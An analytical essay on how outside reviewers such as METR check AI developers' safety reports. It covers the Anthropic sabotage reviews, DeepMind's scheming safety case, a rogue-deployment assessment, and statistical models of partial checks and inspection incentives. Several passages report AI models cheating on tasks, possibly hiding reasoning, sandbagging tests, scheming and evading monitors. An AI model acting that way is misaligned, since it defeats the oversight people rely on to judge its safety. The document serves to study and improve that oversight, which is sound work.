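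An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. Ten of the 12 concern the report's reasoning, and two concern missing information. The most important issue concerns thoughts so simple that the model doesn't need to write them down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but recognising a test or deciding not to mention a goal may not be complex. METR thought the model could in theory do a good deal of this "instinctual" reasoning without Anthropic's tests exposing it, though it considered this unlikely.

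*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that drafting the report and working with METR and an internal review team led the company to substantially revise its threat models. According to the report, this work also supported changes to training meant to make models' reasoning easier to monitor. Anthropic did not accept all of the reviewers' concerns, and thought more time would have resolved some of the disagreements.

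### One survey, reviewed twice

By early 2026, Anthropic's models scored so well on most of its autonomous research tests that the tests could no longer show that a model fell short of the danger level. To argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company asked them whether the model, given better software around it, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought it could.

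METR looked at this survey twice, first in the sabotage review, when it had about three weeks for a report covering eight routes to catastrophe and four general claims. It compared Anthropic's summary with the public system card and found that five of the 16 respondents had initially given a different answer. Three had called the replacement likely, and two had thought it already possible. METR wrote that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. It worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, but classed the problem as minor.

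For the second review, METR spent about seven weeks on one section of another Anthropic report, which relied on the same survey. This time it had the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. It learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. The accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one had not directly answered. METR's first review had repeated an inaccurate statement that it could not check at the time.

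The questions were a bigger problem. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was one in a thousand would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. The survey's title also named the capability level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could nudge employees towards understating the model's abilities. It recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option for chances below 1% or a free choice of percentage.

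METR's second review had more hours per page and better documents, and it found more, as one would hope from a deeper review. But this is a single comparison, and METR had its first review to build on. Anthropic also volunteered that an answer was missing. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though it saw no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard.

### Accepting the conclusion without the argument

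METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion every time, but its agreement relied less and less on the reports. In the pilot, METR found that the evidence for the essential parts, taken together, was rigorous enough to support the conclusion that sabotage risk was low.

METR had two major objections about Opus 4.6. The first concerned Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests and investigations meant to show whether the model had dangerous goals. Many of the tests used artificial scenarios, which METR expected models could recognise as artificial. In its own measurements of what the models could do, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. It cautioned that it had used different infrastructure and different checks for cheating on the two models. The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence, apart from the small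 survey, to put an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do.

METR rated itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR said it would have been less confident without that record.

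METR reviewed the automated R&D section and agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because of its own measurements and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 substantially automating a risky field of science. It also found a gap in the argument that even a better survey would not have closed. Anthropic had treated the absence of full automation as enough to show that the risk was very low, but research might still speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction.

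This matters to an official who has to judge a report before a model is released, when there is no record of public use yet. Such an official should probably have withheld agreement if they had only Anthropic's R&D section to go on. Public use, like behavioural tests, is also better evidence about abilities than about hidden goals.

METR rated each claim separately for its reasoning and its information, and then stated whether it agreed. A regulator can use those ratings, unlike a one-word verdict, to see which arguments to ask the developer to repair.

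Anthropic fixed some of the problems when it revised the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and METR then dropped two significant issues. One was that Anthropic had considered mainly one stage of training when asking where dangerous goals might come from. The other concerned which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Six significant issues remained, including both objections to the alignment assessment and the lack of direct measurements of how well the model could reason without revealing its reasoning.

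### What METR made of the redactions

Anthropic planned to redact parts of the pilot report and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR assessed their scope, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified. They covered details such as how Anthropic filtered training data and how its models differed across generations.

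Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR could confirm this from the full text. This gives readers some assurance that Anthropic did not quietly alter other passages. METR also recommended that the public version summarise the redacted evidence about how far Opus 4 went beyond earlier models. Anthropic then added a statement that it had shared an estimate of the growth in effective compute with METR, but did not publish the figure.

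The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property and was commercially sensitive for another reason. Anthropic made the fifth for public safety, and METR thought it also protected Anthropic's operational security. METR accepted all five redactions but believed Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

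A review of redactions covers only text that a developer wrote into its report and then removed. Anthropic also gave METR information in private correspondence that never appeared in the report, and METR did not assess whether leaving it out was appropriate. The R&D section contained no redactions, yet it relied substantially on non-public evidence. Readers could therefore learn that every redaction was reasonable and still not know about an important omission.

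Anthropic, in turn, reviewed METR's text. For the pilot, it checked for confidential information and changed nothing. In 2026 it had a general right to veto publication, though METR could tell the public that a review was under way. Anthropic didn't use the veto, but knowing about it may make a reviewer write more cautiously. At Anthropic's request, METR rephrased one minor point about training. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

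### What a team found in DeepMind's public text

DeepMind's safety case concerned "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, to cause severe harm by scheming. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, so DeepMind concluded that it could not cause such harm.

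Barrett and colleagues examined this with Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. Reviewers lay the case out as claims, the arguments that connect them, and the supporting evidence. They then check every step for "defeaters", doubts that would invalidate the step if they were true. One defeater for DeepMind's case is that the model might have deliberately underperformed on the tests. The developer has to answer each defeater or explain why the risk it leaves is acceptable. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

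The method also involves judging how strongly the evidence supports a claim, by comparing how likely the result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a model without dangerous stealth abilities would fail a test 95% of the time, while a model with them might fail 60% of the time because the test leaves out tools it would have in real use. A failure is then only about 1.6 times as likely if the model lacks the abilities (0.95 ÷ 0.60), which is weak support for the claim that it lacks them. Barrett and colleagues didn't publish numbers like these because they found the probabilities too subjective. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment.

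Each member of the team first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. They then worked together to define its scope, list ways a model could cause harm, and weigh the evidence. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case was inadequate. In these, they criticised its reliance on the tests, its reliance on human oversight, and its lack of any evidence about the developer's organisation and processes.

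Some of the most useful findings required little of this method. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory it might use, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a research team or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

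The reviewers also found a premise with almost no support. DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. It labelled the support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled people.

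The reviewers offered the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample. One faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more, and no stealth was needed. Their other example, a 2012 trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, falls below their own threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage might not count either if severe harm means incidents that "significantly harm humanity", a description DeepMind had used elsewhere. Until DeepMind defines "severe harm", it's hard to say what would refute the premise.

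The review's harsher judgements have two weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard of a deployment decision, although they acknowledged that it might have been a research exercise. A research paper could reasonably leave out much of what they found missing. Bloomfield was also one of the reviewers, so their praise for Assurance 2.0 is not an independent test of it. The team found it worthwhile to weigh the evidence formally, but found the outputs "not directly useful". Readers can check the findings about undefined terms for themselves, whatever they think of the method.

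The reviewers said that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found early, and asked for the missing information before spending more time. A regulator can do the same at little cost by checking whether a report defines its main terms and scope, and returning it if it doesn't, before assigning people to study the rest.

### METR's own assessment of four companies

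Reviewers who start from a developer's argument may overlook risks that the developer didn't consider. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR chose its own question and asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to shut it down. The public report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, METR's legal adviser on the project. METR also wrote a private report for each company.

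Some of the evidence came from METR's embedded assessment at Anthropic in March, which showed that the company's monitors were easy to evade. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) adds that the researcher who evaded them was standing in for an AI model, and that the monitors would have caught the attacks almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. An AI model has to do much of its planning in text that monitors can read, so METR thought that current models would find the same attacks very hard.

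METR was more independent in the Frontier Risk Report than in the Anthropic reviews because the companies had no right to approve the report. But METR let any company withdraw silently until that company approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise what concerned them, and METR noted this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the design. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

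The report was also written to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. The four rivals may not have taken part otherwise, but this makes the report less useful to a regulator deciding which developer to examine next. It describes risk across the industry but does not establish whether any one company's safety report is accurate.

### What access added

Careful readers can find many problems using only public documents. Anyone could see the undefined terms and unsupported premise in DeepMind's case. METR found similar problems in Anthropic's text, and finding at least one of them required only two public documents. The 2025 sabotage report stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, because a rival with weaker safeguards might give the model more chances for sabotage. The report on Opus 4.6 no longer listed this condition, an omission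 METR classed as significant.

Reviewers could not have corrected the facts without access. Readers could not have learned from the pilot report that training might have put pressure on the model's reasoning, or from the survey summary that one employee had not answered. Access also settled some doubts in Anthropic's favour. For example, an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks, but METR became much less concerned when Anthropic explained that staff had done a basic review of them.

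A correction can also make a reviewer trust the rest of a report less. Anthropic told METR privately that its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This was mildly reassuring about the model, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. That is a sensible reaction for anyone who has sampled a few results and found one wrong.

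In each of these cases, the new information came from Anthropic's answer to a question. Asking questions works when a developer has made a mistake or left something out. If a developer had invented its survey answers, a reviewer with the same access would have received the real survey questions but a false tally of the answers. METR's tests of the models are the main exception, because the developer doesn't supply the results. These tests cover what a model can do and how it behaves, but they can't confirm how the developer trained it.

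### Reviews since May 2026

As of 23 October 2026, METR's list of its risk assessments includes no review of a developer's risk report after May. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August covered an incident, not a developer's risk report.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, from September 2026, criticises Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk for relying largely on subjective evidence. It notes that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the non-public information about these risks. The review recommends giving a third party all the non-public data behind the finding, along with answers to follow-up questions. It offers as a model a report by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on a recent Anthropic risk report.

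Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, can request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

In that report, Anthropic admitted that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

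The filters were still off for this traffic when Anthropic issued its February 2026 risk report. METR reviewed only the report's automated R&D section, not the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer of those two sections probably could not have found the gap without records of which traffic the filters covered.

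## How much a passed partial check proves

Most reviews of safety reports will be partial, like METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. When reviewers check some of a report's claims and find nothing wrong, a regulator has to decide how far to trust the unchecked claims.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives a formula for how much a passed partial check proves. The paper is about AI-generated summaries and descriptions in digital libraries, where staff can check only a few statements before publishing. It did not study safety reports, so applying the formula to them is an inference.

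### Calculating the predictive value of a pass

The predictive value of a pass is the probability that a report is reliable, given that it passed a partial check. In Bańka and Chudziak's calculation, a reliable report has no false claims, and an unreliable report has n claims, f of which are false. A reviewer checks b randomly chosen claims and passes the report if all are true.

Suppose a report has ten claims, two of which are false if the report is unreliable, and the reviewer checks five. There are 252 ways to choose five claims out of ten, and 56 of these miss both false claims. An unreliable report therefore passes with probability 56/252, or about 0.22. If C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims out of n, the general formula is

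q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b).

A reliable report always passes, because it contains nothing false to find. If the reviewer gave the report a probability p of being reliable before checking, then the total probability of a pass is p + (1 − p)q. The part of this that comes from reliable reports is p, so

predictive value = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

With p = 0.5, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22), or about 0.82. A passed check of half the claims therefore raises the reviewer's confidence from 50% to about 82%.

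The example starts at 50% for convenience, because nobody knows what share of safety reports are reliable. Readers who prefer another starting figure can use odds, since a pass multiplies the odds that a report is reliable by 1/q. Here 1/q is 4.5, so someone who started at 90% (odds of 9 to 1) would end at odds of 40.5 to 1, or about 98%. An office that publishes a predictive value should also publish 1/q, so that readers can tell whether a high value came from the check or from the reviewer's existing trust in the developer.

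### How added claims weaken a pass

Now suppose the developer adds 70 true claims, so the report has 80 instead of ten. An unreliable version still has two false claims, and the reviewer still checks five. The reviewer is much less likely to pick a false claim, so q rises to about 0.88 and the predictive value falls to about 0.53.

Suppose half of 100 reports are reliable. If each report has ten claims, all 50 reliable reports pass and so do about 11 unreliable ones, so 50 of the 61 passing reports are reliable. If each has 80 claims, about 44 unreliable reports pass, and only 50 of the 94 passing reports are reliable. Adding claims makes passing easier only for the unreliable reports, because the reliable ones all pass either way.

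The whole table is based on two false claims in an unreliable report and p = 0.5. The middle three columns are for five checks.

| Claims in the report | Chance that an unreliable report passes | Share of all reports that pass | Predictive value of a pass | Checks needed for a value of 0.8 | Checks needed for a value of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
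| 40 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

With p = 0.5, a predictive value of 0.8 requires q, the chance that an unreliable report passes, to be no more than a quarter. If an unreliable report has two false claims, a reviewer who checks half the claims has about a one-in-two chance of missing each false one, and so about a one-in-four chance of missing both. The reviewer therefore has to check half the claims, however long the report is. If an unreliable report had only one false claim, the reviewer would have to check 60 of the 80 claims.

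Bańka and Chudziak also give a rule of thumb for the number of checks, b ≈ (n/f) log(1/q), but it works only when reviewers check a small share of the claims. For the 80-claim report, it gives about 55 checks, but 40 are enough.

This effect can occur without deliberate padding, because reports also grow when developers run more tests, which is a good thing. Bańka and Chudziak suggest either checking more claims as documents get longer or limiting their length. A length limit seems a poor choice for safety reports, because developers would have to leave out evidence. It would be better to have them mark the claims their conclusion depends on.

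### What the experiments tested

Bańka and Chudziak tested their formula on FEVEROUS and FEVER, two datasets of factual claims labeled by whether evidence supports them. They assembled artificial documents of 10 to 80 claims. The unreliable documents contained one, two or five claims that the evidence contradicted or did not settle. For each combination of settings, they built 1,000 documents of each type and simulated 20 checks of every document.

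The results were very close to the formula's predictions. With five checks and two false claims, the predictive value fell from 0.820 for ten-claim documents to 0.532 for 80-claim documents on FEVEROUS, and from 0.818 to 0.533 on FEVER. More checks helped modestly. For 80-claim documents with five false claims, increasing the checks from three to ten raised the predictive value from 0.550 to 0.667.

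When a fifth of the claims were false at every document length, the value fell only from 0.819 to 0.761 as documents grew from ten claims to 80. Length therefore lowers the value most when only a few of a report's claims are false.

These experiments are weaker evidence than they may seem. The simulated reviewer read the correct answer from the label every time, so the wording of the claims did not affect the results. In effect, Bańka and Chudziak confirmed only that random sampling matches the formula that describes it. They acknowledge that they did not test real AI-generated documents or human fact-checkers, and that in real documents some claims matter more than others and errors may be related.

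Another problem with safety reports is that n depends on how reviewers count claims. A statement that a model refused 97% of dangerous requests in each of three languages could count as one claim or three. And no random sample of the report's claims can include a fact that the developer left out.

### When a check misses a false claim

A reviewer can check a false claim and still accept it. Let d be the chance that checking a false claim exposes it. If the sample contains k false claims and the misses are independent, the reviewer misses all of them with probability (1 − d)ᵏ.

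Take the 80-claim report again, with two false claims and 40 checks, and let d = 0.8. The sample misses both false claims with probability 0.247, contains exactly one with probability 0.506, and contains both with probability 0.247. An unreliable report therefore passes with probability

q = 0.247 + 0.506 × 0.2 + 0.247 × 0.04 ≈ 0.36.

The predictive value falls from 0.80 to about 0.74. The reviewer could get back to 0.80 by checking ten more claims, for a total of 50.

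Extra checks can't always make up for a low d. If d is 0.3, a reviewer who checks all 80 claims misses both false ones 49% of the time, and the predictive value is only 0.67. Invented evidence can make d much lower. The reviewer then needs a different kind of check, such as re-running a test instead of reading about it.

Reviewers can also wrongly flag a true claim. If they did this once in a hundred checks, about a third of reliable reports would fail a 40-claim review (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). The predictive value of a pass would hardly change, because the false alarms would remove reliable and unreliable reports at about the same rate. But the office would hold up many sound reports unless it let developers respond before failing their reports.

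### Checking the claims that matter most

If one false claim made a report unreliable, few long reports would count as reliable. METR listed 12 issues with Anthropic's pilot sabotage report and still agreed with its conclusion. A regulator cares mainly about the claims that would overturn the conclusion if they were false, and should make sure a reviewer checks them.

Suppose the report's conclusion depends on eight of the 80 claims, and an unreliable report has two false claims among those eight. A reviewer who checks five of the eight misses both false claims with probability 6/56, or about 0.11. If the checks are perfect, the predictive value is about 0.90, compared with 0.53 for five checks spread over the whole report. A reviewer choosing claims at random from the whole report would need to check more than 50 to reach the same value.

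This improvement depends on having the right list. If there is a 20% chance that the report's conclusion depends on both false claims but the reviewer's list omits them, q rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.11, or about 0.29, and the value drops to 0.78. A developer that knows which claims reviewers always check could also take less care with the others. Both problems are good reasons to check some claims outside the list.

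Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has a similar policy for reviewing safety cases. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) tells inspectors to read the main claims and arguments broadly, then take most of their samples from areas that are highly significant, new or very uncertain, though they may take a few from less significant areas. It also recommends the "deep thin slice", in which an inspector follows a narrow topic through several layers of references to the original evidence. An inspector who is short of time should take fewer samples rather than examine each one less thoroughly.

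Dallas says three or four samples are enough for most inspections of whether a plant matches its documents. That looks far too few by Bańka and Chudziak's formula, but Dallas expects weaknesses to be widespread, writing that a weakness "is most unlikely to be an isolated case". If half of the 80 claims in an unreliable report were weak, four random checks would give a predictive value of about 0.95, compared with 0.53 if only two were weak. Dallas's rule therefore suits an organisation that is careless almost everywhere much better than a careful developer with one or two serious errors.

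A little evidence suggests that faults cluster in safety reports. METR found more faults in Anthropic's employee survey when it examined the survey again. This fits Dallas's advice to pursue a weakness once it is found. Inspectors may need more samples to learn how widespread the weakness is, but they can check those samples for that weakness alone.

Nuclear inspectors can also accept a company's assurance without supporting evidence in some cases, such as when the safety case would stand without it. If the matter is central to the case, they must ask for further evidence, even if the company has to repeat the work behind the assurance. Under these rules, Anthropic's answers about how it trained Opus 4 would not have been enough on their own, because its argument about hidden reasoning depended on them.

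### Tracing and combining confidence

To find the claims that a report's conclusion depends on, assessors start with the conclusion and work down to the evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) does this for part of a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks, using the Assurance 2.0 method. In that case, the developer claims it would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline. This claim depends on three others: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the system goes offline within one more day.

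Even if all three claims are true, seven days is enough only if staff move from each step to the next without delay. The developer supports the last step with a successful test of its shutdown procedure, but the test is useful evidence only if it resembled a real emergency. Evidence that staff would ignore the procedure under pressure would be a reason to doubt that it did. A reviewer who samples sentences from a report could easily miss such assumptions, because authors often don't write them down.

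Barrett and colleagues then combined their confidence in the parts. The probability that several independent claims are all true is the product of their probabilities. If a conclusion depends on ten such claims, and each deserves 95% confidence, the conclusion deserves only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The seven-day claim had seven components, counting the assumptions, so the assessors would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% for the whole claim. They thought this would be extremely difficult for any of the components, and the seven-day claim was only a small part of a full safety case.

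This also limits what deep checks can achieve when they cover only some of the claims. Suppose a reviewer starts with 95% confidence in each of ten necessary claims, and a thorough check raises confidence in a claim to 99%. Checking five claims raises joint confidence from 60% to about 74%. Even if the reviewer became certain of those five, joint confidence would reach only 77% because the other five would remain unchecked. Checking all ten would raise it to 90%. An office that wants high confidence in a conclusion therefore has to look at every necessary claim, and the number of necessary claims may determine how many hours the review needs.

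But the claims will rarely be equally doubtful. If nine claims each have a 99% chance of being true and a tenth has a 60% chance, the chance that all ten are true is about 55%. Raising the weak claim to 95% would increase that to 87%, while making one of the strong claims certain would add less than one percentage point. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers prioritize doubts by how likely each is to be justified, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to settle. Regulators could use the same criteria to choose which claims to check.

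### What dependence changes

The 60% figure assumes that learning one claim is true wouldn't change the reviewer's confidence in the others. Claims in a safety report are often related, because the same team ran the tests or the same logging system recorded them. If a fault in the logs were the only possible source of error, and it would make all ten claims false, joint confidence would be 95%. At the other extreme, if no two claims could be false at once, the ten 5% doubts would add up and joint confidence would be 50%. Without knowing how the claims are related, a reviewer can say only that joint confidence is between 50% and 95%.

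When several claims depend on the same thing, a reviewer should check that thing. If ten claims rely on one logging system, the reviewer could learn more about all ten by spending an afternoon testing that system than by spending it on one claim. But if the reviewer checks the claims against those same logs, ten passes may provide little more evidence than one.

Dependence has the opposite effect when a developer offers several pieces of evidence and any one of them would be enough. Two independent safeguards that each work 90% of the time fail together only 1% of the time. If the same trick defeats both, they fail together 10% of the time. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use one rule for claims that must all hold and another for alternatives. They acknowledge that both rules assume independent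 evidence, and that this assumption often fails in practice, for example when several metrics use the same dataset or AI model.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend multiplying probabilities or adding up doubts for general use, although they had earlier proposed both. The results are always very low for a large argument and hardly reflect how the argument works. Their new method calculates confidence differently depending on whether two claims cover different situations or support the same point in different ways. In the latter case, the second claim should increase confidence.

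Multiplying confidence levels can also give a developer that spells out ten assumptions a lower score than one that leaves the same assumptions unstated. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. These calculations seem best used to compare claims and decide where to look next. A regulator shouldn't make "95% joint confidence" a condition of approval, because developers could meet it by stating fewer assumptions.

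### How confident an official needs to be

The confidence an official needs before approving a report depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let L be the loss from approving an unreliable report and V the loss from refusing a reliable one, such as the benefits people miss while a safe model is held back. If the predictive value of a pass is v, approval has an expected loss of (1 − v)L and refusal has an expected loss of vV. Approval is the better choice when (1 − v)L is no greater than vV, which means that

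v ≥ L / (V + L).

Bańka and Chudziak derive the same threshold, with V as the gain from accepting a reliable document. The official's threshold is 0.8 if wrong approval is four times as bad as wrong refusal, and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad. The next table gives the number of checks needed to reach these thresholds for the 80-claim report, with two false claims, random sampling and p = 0.5.

| Loss from wrong approval, relative to wrong refusal | Value needed | Checks needed if d = 1 | Checks needed if d = 0.8 |
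|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 times | 0.80 | 40 | 50 |
| 9 times | 0.90 | 53 | 67 |
| 99 times | 0.99 | 72 | Checking all 80 gives only 0.96 |

In the last row, a reviewer whose checks expose false claims 80% of the time can't reach the threshold even by checking all 80 claims. Each check would also have to be better, with d at about 0.9. This is why riskier systems need deeper review as well as broader review. An official might accept the developer's account of a test for a low-risk system, but may need someone to re-run the test and read the logs for a system that could contribute to many deaths.

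Aviation regulators already require more independent checks for more critical software. Slides by Rushby (2017) show that the standard for aircraft software sets 26 objectives at Level D and requires independent checks for five of them. At Level A, which covers the most critical software, it sets 71 objectives and requires independent checks for 33. The number of objectives that need independent checks rises more than sixfold between the two levels, while the total number of objectives nearly triples.

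High stakes also make small doubts about a report more important. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Its main claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Suppose an official is 95% confident in such a claim and thinks the chance of harm is 1 in 100 if it is wrong. The overall chance could then be about 6 in 10,000 (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01), mostly because of the 5% chance that the claim is wrong. Further work to find out whether the claim is true would reduce this figure more than further work to make the agent safer.

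An official whose confidence falls short can ask for more checks instead of refusing permanently. If confidence is 0.74 and the threshold is 0.80, ten more checks might settle the matter, and they are worth making if they cost less than the mistake they could prevent. Agreeing on L and V is harder, since nobody can measure them precisely and a developer may weigh them differently from the public. If wrong approval is nine times as harmful as wrong refusal, the public needs confidence of 0.9. A developer that would bear all of the harm from a delay but only a tenth of the harm from an accident would need just 0.47, so with p = 0.5 it would release the model without any outside check.

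## How the prospect of review changes what developers report

Developers know that someone may check their safety reports, and some will be more honest because of it. Review can therefore improve even the reports that nobody checks. The size of this effect depends on what a developer could gain from a false statement, how likely the statement is to be exposed, and how much exposure would harm the developer. An official who gives every report a 50% chance of being reliable, before checking anything, overlooks this effect by treating reliability as a fixed fact about developers.

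### When honesty pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people who consider breaking a rule weigh the gain against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply his reasoning to the training of AI models. It applies just as well to a developer deciding whether to put a false statement in a safety report. Such a developer does better to be honest when

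a·D·K ≥ g.

Here g is what the developer gains by misreporting, such as the revenue from releasing a model a month early, and K is everything it loses if reviewers expose the false statement. The chance that the office reviews the report is a, and the chance that a review exposes a false statement is D. If the office reviews half of all reports and exposes half of the false ones it reviews, a false report has a one in four chance of being exposed, so K has to be at least four times g.

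The condition assumes that the developer keeps the gain, such as the revenue from the extra month, even after exposure. If the developer had to give up the gain, the condition would be a·D·(K + g) ≥ g, and a penalty of three times the gain would be enough in the same example.

The expected punishment for a false report is the chance that it is reviewed, times the chance that the review detects the falsehood, times the penalty, so a regulator can't rely on one of these alone. An office that reads every report but never checks the underlying evidence might have a 2% chance of detecting a well-made table of invented test results. To deter the developer, the penalty would then have to be 50 times what it gains by inventing them.

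The condition also covers only statements that the developer knows to be false. When Anthropic told METR that there had been negligible training pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning, it appears to have made an honest mistake. A penalty can't deter a mistake that nobody has noticed, although it might make a developer check more carefully before answering.

### When the regulator decides as it goes

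The office decides how many reports to review based on what developers do. If every developer is honest, reviews find no misreporting, and the office will want to spend its money on something else. Once it stops reviewing, developers again benefit from misreporting. Economists call this situation the inspection game.

Suppose a review costs the office c, and exposing a false report is worth V to it. If a share m of reports are false, a review exposes one with probability m·D, so it is worth m·D·V on average. The office is indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing when this equals c, which happens when

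m = c/(D·V).

Developers are indifferent between honesty and misreporting when

a = g/(D·K).

These are the only rates at which neither side wants to change its behavior. If c = 1, D = 0.5, V = 20, g = 1 and K = 4, the misreporting rate is 1/(0.5 × 20), or 10%, and the review rate is 1/(0.5 × 4), or 50%. In a batch of 20 reports, an average of two are false. The office reviews ten of the 20 and, on average, exposes one false report for every two batches.

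| Situation | Share of reports that are false | Share that the office reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10% | 50% |
| Penalty K doubles to 8 | 10% | 25% |
| Detection D rises to 0.8 at the same cost | 6.25% | 31% |
| Value of a catch V doubles to 40 | 5% | 50% |

The second row is surprising because doubling the penalty saves the office money but doesn't make reports more honest. At the old rate of review, the heavier penalty makes misreporting less attractive, so developers do it less. The office then finds fewer false reports and cuts back on reviews until misreporting is again worth the risk. Better detection does make reports more honest, because each review is then worth more to the office, which will keep reviewing even when false reports are rarer.

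Officials may also dislike reviews that find nothing, since these annoy developers and look wasteful. Agarwal and colleagues include a penalty for such reviews in their version of the game. If each review of an honest report lowered the office's payoff by one extra unit in the example above, misreporting would settle at about 18% instead of 10%. A legislature that wants honest reports should avoid criticising its regulator for reviews that find nothing.

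In practice, the two sides may never settle at these rates. Agarwal and colleagues study a version in which one AI model answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. They find that the predicted balance is generally unstable when both models adjust gradually. They responded by changing the rewards as training went on, which cut false answers on programming benchmarks by up to 52%. Companies are only loosely comparable to trained models, but a regulator that audits less after a quiet year and more after a scandal follows a similar cycle.

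### The paradox of penalties in the laboratory

Many field studies have failed to find that heavier punishment reduces crime. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, points out that the inspection game could explain this, since controllers respond to punishments as well as criminals. When both sides try to outsmart each other, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour, as Rauhut (2015) puts it in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*

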